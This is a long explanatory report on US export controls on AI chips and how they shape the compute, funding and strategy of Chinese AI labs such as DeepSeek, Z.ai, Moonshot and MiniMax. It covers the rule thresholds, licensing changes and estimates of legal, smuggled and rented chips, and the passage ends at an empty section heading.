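# US chip export controls and the strategy of China's leading AI labs: is the limit chips or money?

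## The labs, the chips and the question

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. AI chips are the processors used to build and run large AI models, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. Chinese labs have fewer chips than their leading American rivals, and most of them also have much less money, so the effects of the two shortages are easy to confuse. Would a Chinese lab get further if it had more money, or only if more chips were for sale? Liang Wenfeng, who founded the lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the chip embargo was.

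### What the chips do

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a computer has to do multiplications and additions with billions of them. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, also called a GPU or an accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a benchmark, can do about a thousand trillion operations a second. People call this kind of computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations).

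One chip does not get far with a large model. Take GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Beijing lab Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the model has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from roughly 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

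6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, which is a respectable rate in practice, would need more than 250 years for this. Ten thousand of them would need about nine days. (The sum is only an illustration. It says nothing about which chips Z.ai used, and it leaves out failed runs and the later stages of training.)

Memory is the other reason for using many chips. At two bytes each, 320 billion parameters take up 640 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training takes far more memory because the system must also store information about how to adjust each parameter. A typical setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 5 terabytes here, which would fill 64 H100s before the system processed any text.

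This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Its speed matters as much as its size. To produce one token for one user, the hardware must fetch all 18 billion active parameters. At one byte each, over an H100's memory link, the fetch takes about five thousandths of a second, while the arithmetic takes less than a hundredth of that. Operators can share each fetch among many users, but every user's conversation also takes up memory. A chip that has plenty of arithmetic capacity but little memory is therefore poorly suited to running models. Z.ai serves its customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It named the chips' memory capacity and bandwidth as its main technical constraint, especially for inputs of up to a million tokens. Its engineers rewrote the software so that the chips do extra arithmetic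 to reduce memory traffic.

Training also depends on the interconnect, the links that let many chips exchange data and work as one system. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the text, then all the groups pool their corrections to the parameters before any group can start the next step. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and if the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Ten thousand chips scattered over a dozen cities are therefore much less useful to a lab than ten thousand in one building.

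Because chips differ so much, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. A chip with half the H100's peak speed counts as a half. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, compares chips by peak operations per second and warns that actual performance may vary. The unit leaves out memory and interconnect, so it overstates the practical performance of a chip that is fast at arithmetic but short of memory.

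### Three uses for the same chips

A lab uses its chips for training, experiments and inference. Training creates a model or improves an existing one. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test an idea before committing a full training run to it, and most never lead to a product. Inference runs the finished model for users.

All three draw on the same stock of chips, and Z.ai's year shows how they compete for it. In February 2026 the company was so short of compute that it restricted new sign-ups; users complained and its shares fell by 23%. But chips used to serve customers can't be used for training, where they are valuable too. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 with the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and spent a month on more of the final stage of training, in which a model practises long tasks and learns from the results. The share of coding tasks that the model completed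 from start to finish rose by more than half. Z.ai designed the test itself, but the comparison is fairly clean because the company changed little else.

Experiments are the easiest of the three to cut, because customers don't notice and the harm appears only later, when the next model is worse than it might have been.

The chips are not fully interchangeable, either. Z.ai describes its Chinese-made chips as a main resource for inference. Such a lab could have enough chips to serve its users and still lack the ones it wants for training. "Short of compute" can therefore mean different things at different labs, or in different parts of the same lab.

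### Who the developers are

Eight companies matter most here. Four are large technology groups with their own data centres and big cash flows from other businesses. The other four are specialist labs that do little besides build and sell models.

| Developer | Main business or origin | Ownership | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen |
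| ByteDance | Short-video apps, among them Douyin and TikTok | Private: founders, staff and investment funds | Doubao, Seed |
| Tencent | WeChat and video games | Listed in Hong Kong | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Web search | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Ernie |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Private, under Liang's control; outside investors since June 2026 | DeepSeek V and R series |
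| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up from 2023 | Venture investors, with Alibaba and Tencent among the early ones | Kimi |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Offshoot of Tsinghua University from 2019 | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026; Alibaba and Tencent invested in 2023 | GLM |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up from 2021, by former researchers of the AI firm SenseTime | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026; Alibaba holds about 11% | MiniMax M series, Hailuo (video) |

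The big groups' model teams share their companies' chips with cloud customers and with the systems that pick advertisements and videos. The chips Alibaba or Tencent owns are therefore an upper limit on what the Qwen or Hunyuan team gets from the company's own data centres. The same is true in America. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and it is unclear whether Google's own lab, DeepMind, had more compute to work with at the end of 2025 than OpenAI did.

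The specialist labs depend on outside money, which was plentiful in 2026. DeepSeek had taken none until June, when it closed a round of more than $7 billion. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. By November the company had raised a second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly $16 billion and listed powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. DeepSeek has not disclosed the sum, but company registration records indicate who took part. Yicai Global, in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, found Tencent and CATL at the top again, followed by many others, including the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. At the company's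 current valuation of about $92 billion, the new investors' combined 17.3% stake is worth about $16 billion, which is consistent with the reported sum.

Moonshot AI sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Its model Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, attracted the investors. By early August, the company was already raising its next round, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

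Z.ai and MiniMax are listed and must publish accounts, so their finances are easier to see. In the first half of 2026 Z.ai took in about $142 million and spent about $317 million on research and development. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million, nearly four times that of a year earlier, and a gross profit of $20.8 million. Neither company could pay for a large stock of chips out of these sales. In July MiniMax sold new shares and convertible bonds, and it plans to spend about $1.6 billion of the proceeds on computing infrastructure and model development by the end of 2027.

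MiniMax rents computing power from Alibaba, a competitor that owns 11.36% of the company, makes a rival family of models and buys some of MiniMax's model services. *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (MiniMax, 2026) reports that the lab spent $75.9 million on Alibaba's cloud services in 2025, equal to 30% of its research and development spending, and almost as much in the first six months of 2026. In August the two companies agreed to raise the ceiling on these purchases for 2026 from $115 million to $300 million. The higher ceiling allows MiniMax to buy more but doesn't guarantee that Alibaba will have the chips to rent out. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho says he expects fierce competition for computing power inside China. He thinks Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed because they would have to rent from their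 rivals.

### More money or more chips?

Economists call a limit a binding constraint if loosening it would raise output while loosening the other limits alone would not. Suppose a bakery has one oven that bakes 40 loaves an hour and enough flour for 100. A second oven would double output, while more flour would add nothing, so the oven is the binding constraint. Removing one binding constraint can make another limit bind. With three ovens, the bakery could bake 120 loaves an hour, but it would run out of flour first, so flour would become the binding constraint.

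A lab that wants more chips may face one of three different situations. It may be unable to get more at any price, it may be able to get them only at an inflated price, or it may be unable to afford them even at the ordinary price. Suppose a chip ordinarily costs $30,000 and three imaginary labs each spend what they can.

| | Budget | Price per chip | Chips it gets | Chips with $30 million more | Chips if sales were free at $30,000 |
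|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A: sellers will part with only 6,000 | $300 million | $30,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Lab B: inflated price | $300 million | $50,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 | 10,000 |
| Lab C: too little money | $180 million | $30,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |

Labs A, B and C each have 6,000 chips and want more, so their chip counts don't show what limits them. The difference appears only when funding or export rules change. Extra money would not help Lab A, which already has $120 million it cannot spend on chips, but Lab C could put all of it into chips. Unrestricted chip sales would help Labs A and B a great deal but would not help Lab C.

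Taken literally, Liang's claim puts DeepSeek in the position of Lab A. Lab B could get more chips with either more money or a freer market, so under the strict definition neither is *the* binding constraint, and "chips or money?" has no single answer for Lab B. The controls affect such a lab roughly as a tax of two thirds on every chip would.

Real labs do not fit neatly into either case. Ho told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, while SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity. Such a wait looks like Lab A's problem, but it is Lab B's if a higher bid would move a buyer up the queue. In either case, money spent today may still buy a chip in 2028. A lab can also face both problems at once if it cannot get Nvidia's best chips for training at any price and cannot afford to rent all the inference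 capacity it would like.

The answer determines what export controls can achieve. Labs like Lab A go without every chip the controls withhold, and subsidies from Beijing can't make up for the loss until someone manufactures more chips. Labs like Lab B can buy their way around the controls if their backers give them enough money. Labs like Lab C would have the same number of chips under strict or lax controls.

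It also determines how useful the new funding is. The $16 billion that investors reportedly put into DeepSeek would buy many chips at ordinary prices and fewer at inflated ones. If no more chips are available, the money has to go into salaries, software that gets more out of the chips DeepSeek already has, or deposits on chips that have not been made yet.

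## What the US rules restrict, and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export rules, which set limits on what a chip can do. Anyone who wants to send a chip above those limits to China has to apply to BIS for a licence. BIS decides applications under a published licence policy, which can be a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", meaning approval is possible, usually with conditions.

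Whether a Chinese lab can buy a given chip therefore depends on how BIS measures the chip, where it sets the limit and how it treats license applications. The government changed all three between 2022 and 2026, and Nvidia twice redesigned its products to comply.

The rules also apply outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American designs, software and machinery, so the US government claims authority over those chips wherever they are. A Malaysian company that sells an H100 server to a Chinese one needs a licence from BIS, just as a seller in California would.

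### How BIS scores a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many AI chips work twice as fast when the bit length halves, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at 8 bits as at 16. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

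Nvidia's data sheets give 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the A100 (its main AI chip of 2020), 989 trillion for the H100 and 148 trillion for the H20, a later model for the Chinese market. Half of each figure is the number of steps:

A100: 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

(Nvidia's advertising often shows figures twice as high. Those assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip, and TPP does not count that.)

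| Chip | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Interconnect, gigabytes per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory and interconnect. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 has much more memory and can read it over 40% faster.

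### From the A800 to the H20

Under BIS's first limit, set on 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. BIS's default was to refuse the licence. The A100 met both thresholds, with a score 4% above the minimum and an interconnect speed exactly at it.

Nvidia had to lower only one of them. Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, explains why this surprised officials. They knew the rule would stop the A100 and H100, and they expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that fit the rule. But Nvidia builds redundancy into its chips to work around manufacturing defects, which let it alter finished ones. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their interconnect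 without reducing their arithmetic speed, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100.

Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly those twelve months exceeded $9 billion. That total covers all its products, so it is an upper limit on sales of the A800 and H800, but Allen believes Chinese customers bought an enormous number of those chips.

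The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links, and the A800 and H800 went off the market. With this limit alone, manufacturers could have sold smaller chips, each with a TPP just under 4,800, for customers to join together. BIS therefore added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

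Below this limit BIS created a second band, where exporters could use a licence exception for China if they notified the agency first. The band covers chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368 with a density of 2.9, so it falls below the band. Its score is 32 points too low for the first condition, and its density is 0.3 too low for the second.

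The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but has about 85% less arithmetic capacity. The 2023 rule did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100, with a faster connection. An H20 can fetch the active parameters of GLM-5.3-Flash in about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 for an H100. The H20 is therefore weak at training, but it can be better than the H100 at producing text for a small number of users. As a result, the rule restricted training far more than inference.

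In 2023, BIS also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so ByteDance could not avoid it by taking delivery in Singapore. Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad could still rent the H100, but Allen notes that they could not legally buy it and that it was never legally available in China.

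### Memory, other countries and the H20 halt

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the next package of rules, dated 2 December 2024, which added or revised controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment, and the software and technology for both. The memory limit was low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production, including those from the South Korean manufacturers SK Hynix and Samsung. It applied only to memory not yet packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, but Huawei and other Chinese chip designers could no longer buy stacks for their own products.

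In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. The United States and 18 close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while most other countries would have had an allowance, as standard 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. China would still have had none, but the caps on other countries would have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent there or have diverted to them.

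In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half, and the old text remained in the regulations in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the replacement, notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

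In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company this way, without publishing a new limit or asking for comments. The letter also covered any other chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials that it could no longer use. For about three months it had no licences and no data-centre AI chip that it could sell in China without one.

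In July Nvidia said the government had promised to approve H20 sales after all. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Within five months the H20 had gone from legal to unavailable to legal for a fee, with no change to its design.

### The H200 and Beijing's veto

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. BIS wrote the licence policy for this in January 2026. Chips still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains under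 the presumption of denial.

The policy requires the exporter to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. The exporter may ship China no more than half the volume of the same product that it has shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its share, because the chips enter the country from Taiwan for testing and incur a 25% import duty before they leave for China.

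On paper this was the largest loosening since 2022. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips shrinks from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This 6.7-fold reduction equals the ratio of the H200's score to the H20's. The calculation treats the H200 as a chip that China can buy, but sales have turned out to depend on Beijing as well as Washington.

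The Chinese government had begun to discourage purchases while the H20 was the best chip on offer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, before the halt, to about $50 million in the quarter to October, when licences were available again. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors for the missing orders. The 15% charge may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain a 99% fall on its own.

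The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. If the number is right, the stockpile equals more than a third of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing was reluctant to let the country depend more on American technology. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that are there legally have already passed the American controls.

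A Chinese lab waiting for one of these H200s could not get it sooner by paying more or through looser US rules, because its own government is withholding the chip. Beijing's caution is at least partly a response to Washington, since the H20 letter had shown how quickly the supply could stop. Still, any estimate of how much the US controls hurt Chinese labs in 2026 has to leave out the chips that the United States had approved and China had not. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, which is a large share for domestic manufacturers to replace.

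Colette Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping the US-approved chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She ran the company between Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive in the second week of November and his return on the 23rd. The Express Tribune (2026), under the same headline, added that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. A stock of undelivered H200s could explain the halt, but that is a guess.

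### The rule on renting abroad

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to import. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in 2009 and confirmed in 2014. BIS considered that a company providing computing power over the internet was not exporting anything, because the hardware stayed where it was. A data centre in Malaysia could buy H100s and rent all of them to a Chinese lab.

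*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to BIS.

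The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres, rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The same applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

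"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide roughly 760 H100s or about 330 B200s to Chinese customers without needing a licence under this part of the rule. According to Allen, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a model from December 2024, took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score as H100s. On 758 such chips the run would take 153 days, so a lab could train a model like V3 while staying under the threshold. It would have no chips left for experiments or users during that time, however, and the best models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did.

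To stop operators from splitting a large cluster into several buildings with 750 H100s each, the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Unlinked sites would each have their own allowance, but they would be of little use for one big training run. They would be more useful for inference, where one site can answer a user without the others. Like the 2023 rule, this one probably restricts training more than inference, although BIS says it is meant to cover both.

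It is less clear how to count customers. Wiley Rein describes the threshold as the computing power a data centre provides to "an entity" headquartered in China, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and measures access across the whole data centre. If operators have to add their customers together, ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit, but if they count each customer separately, the same data centre could serve dozens of such start-ups. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how computing power is added up towards it to be key issues in the public comments.

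The rules exempt computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers. This matters to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on such systems. But a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

The licence requirement can also arise after a sale. For example, if a data centre in Thailand legally buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and offers them to a Chinese lab two years later, the change of use counts as a new transfer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not remove the requirement. Many US export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts,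 but the controls on these chips do not.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese firms.

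BIS can add countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system. It may put the companies involved on the Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence for American goods.

A third part covers companies that design their own chips and have a contract manufacturer such as TSMC make them. Under a rule from January 2025, the manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted when the designer, or its parent, comes from a country that needs a licence. Without that change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia might have set up a design firm there and ordered its own. Finally, the November rule formally repeals the 2025 diffusion rule. That rule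 would have let each buyer in most countries receive small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. The new threshold for Chinese customers is less than half of that.

BIS issued the rule during a fragile trade truce. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that this was the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Many in Congress want stricter controls. The House has passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access itself, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for advanced chips. A statute would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which the administration can rewrite or suspend, as it did with the H20 policy.

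Data centres that served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS would presumably cut off their supply of new chips, which is a serious threat because cloud companies have to replace their hardware every few years. The legal position of the existing contracts is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", and operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

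## How Chinese labs get computing power, and how much they have

Chinese companies have had five sources of computing power since the controls began: foreign chips they bought before the rules, chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules, smuggled chips, chips they rent abroad, and Chinese-made chips. Nobody publishes a full count of any of them. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, spring 2026) is the most detailed attempt to add them up. It gives a 90% range for each main source, meaning an estimated 90% chance that the range contains the true number.

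| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and AMD's counterpart, before October 2022 | 201,000 | 63,000 | |
| A800s and H800s, 2022 to 2023 | 238,000 | 155,000 | |
| H20s and AMD's counterpart | 1.53 million | 245,000 | |
| All legal imports | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
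| Rented abroad | | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figures for smuggling and rental are the least certain, because smugglers hide what they do and cloud companies don't say who their customers are. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

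### Chips bought legally

In 2021 High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s for its trading models. High-Flyer put the cost at 1 billion yuan, or roughly $155 million. US export rules did not yet restrict the A100, but a Chinese start-up founded in 2023 could not have bought the same cluster legally.

Stockpiled chips are soon much slower than new ones, though. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100s. About 1,300 of Nvidia's newer B200s would match them. All the A100s in China make up only about 2% of the total in the table. The A100 count is also the least certain of those for legally sold chips, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and did not report how many went to China.

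The chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market added far more. In a single year the A800 and H800 brought in more than twice as much computing power as all the A100s before them. The H20 then sold in much larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total bill for H20s at almost $18 billion, which works out at about $12,000 per chip if ChinaTalk's count is right. That looks cheap next to an H100, but the H20 does only 15% of the H100's arithmetic:

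$18 billion ÷ 224,000 H100-equivalents ≈ $80,000 per H100-equivalent

The H20 was a very expensive way to buy computing power for training. It was much better value for inference, where its memory matters, so the 460,000 in the table understates what the legal imports are worth to a company that serves many users.

Washington and Beijing had almost closed this route by late 2025, but the H200 could reopen it on a larger scale than ever. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 policy could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. ChinaTalk left the H200 out because the orders were unconfirmed. The 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong in November would add more computing power than all the legal imports in the table combined. *How much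 US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) mentions a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer, so at least eight buyers would have to share those 600,000 chips.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling have grown as more cases have come to light. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites two senior Biden officials who thought that about 25,000 restricted chips were in the country. (Hopper is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200.) CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to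 40%.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It examined both the export side and the Chinese side of the trade. On the export side, it collected every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations. The chips in these allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. And according to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

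Neither case is proven. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, and the chips missing from a Malaysian data centre may be outside China. Epoch AI therefore discounted the alleged amounts, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The estimate depends mostly on this guess, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, the true amount is ten times the detected amount, and at 80% it is only a quarter more.

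On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by what each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The two estimates are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent because both use a few of the same cases.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower partly because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI make different guesses about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates only 23% more chips but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that more of them were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, so another big indictment could change it again.

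China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap of this size, though two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons.

A few of the cases show what buyers pay. One broker's 4,800 chips cost $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million in China, or about $48,000 each. Another broker's roughly 2,000 chips cost $50 million and sold for $103 million. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could generally be 1.5 to 2 times the original price. Buyers also don't get Nvidia's repair service, and ChinaTalk doubts how well such chips work in large clusters, where breakdowns are routine. But many purchases are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, traced at least 56 restricted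 chips to Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026, at about $30,000 each.

Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the United States has to stop them before they arrive. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the department had stalled Megaspeed's listing for months. According to *"중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), the government also raised the number of export control officers it posts abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 in 2026, and wants 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them. Meanwhile, the new limits on renting and Beijing's hold on the H200 probably make smuggled chips more attractive.

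### Rented computing power

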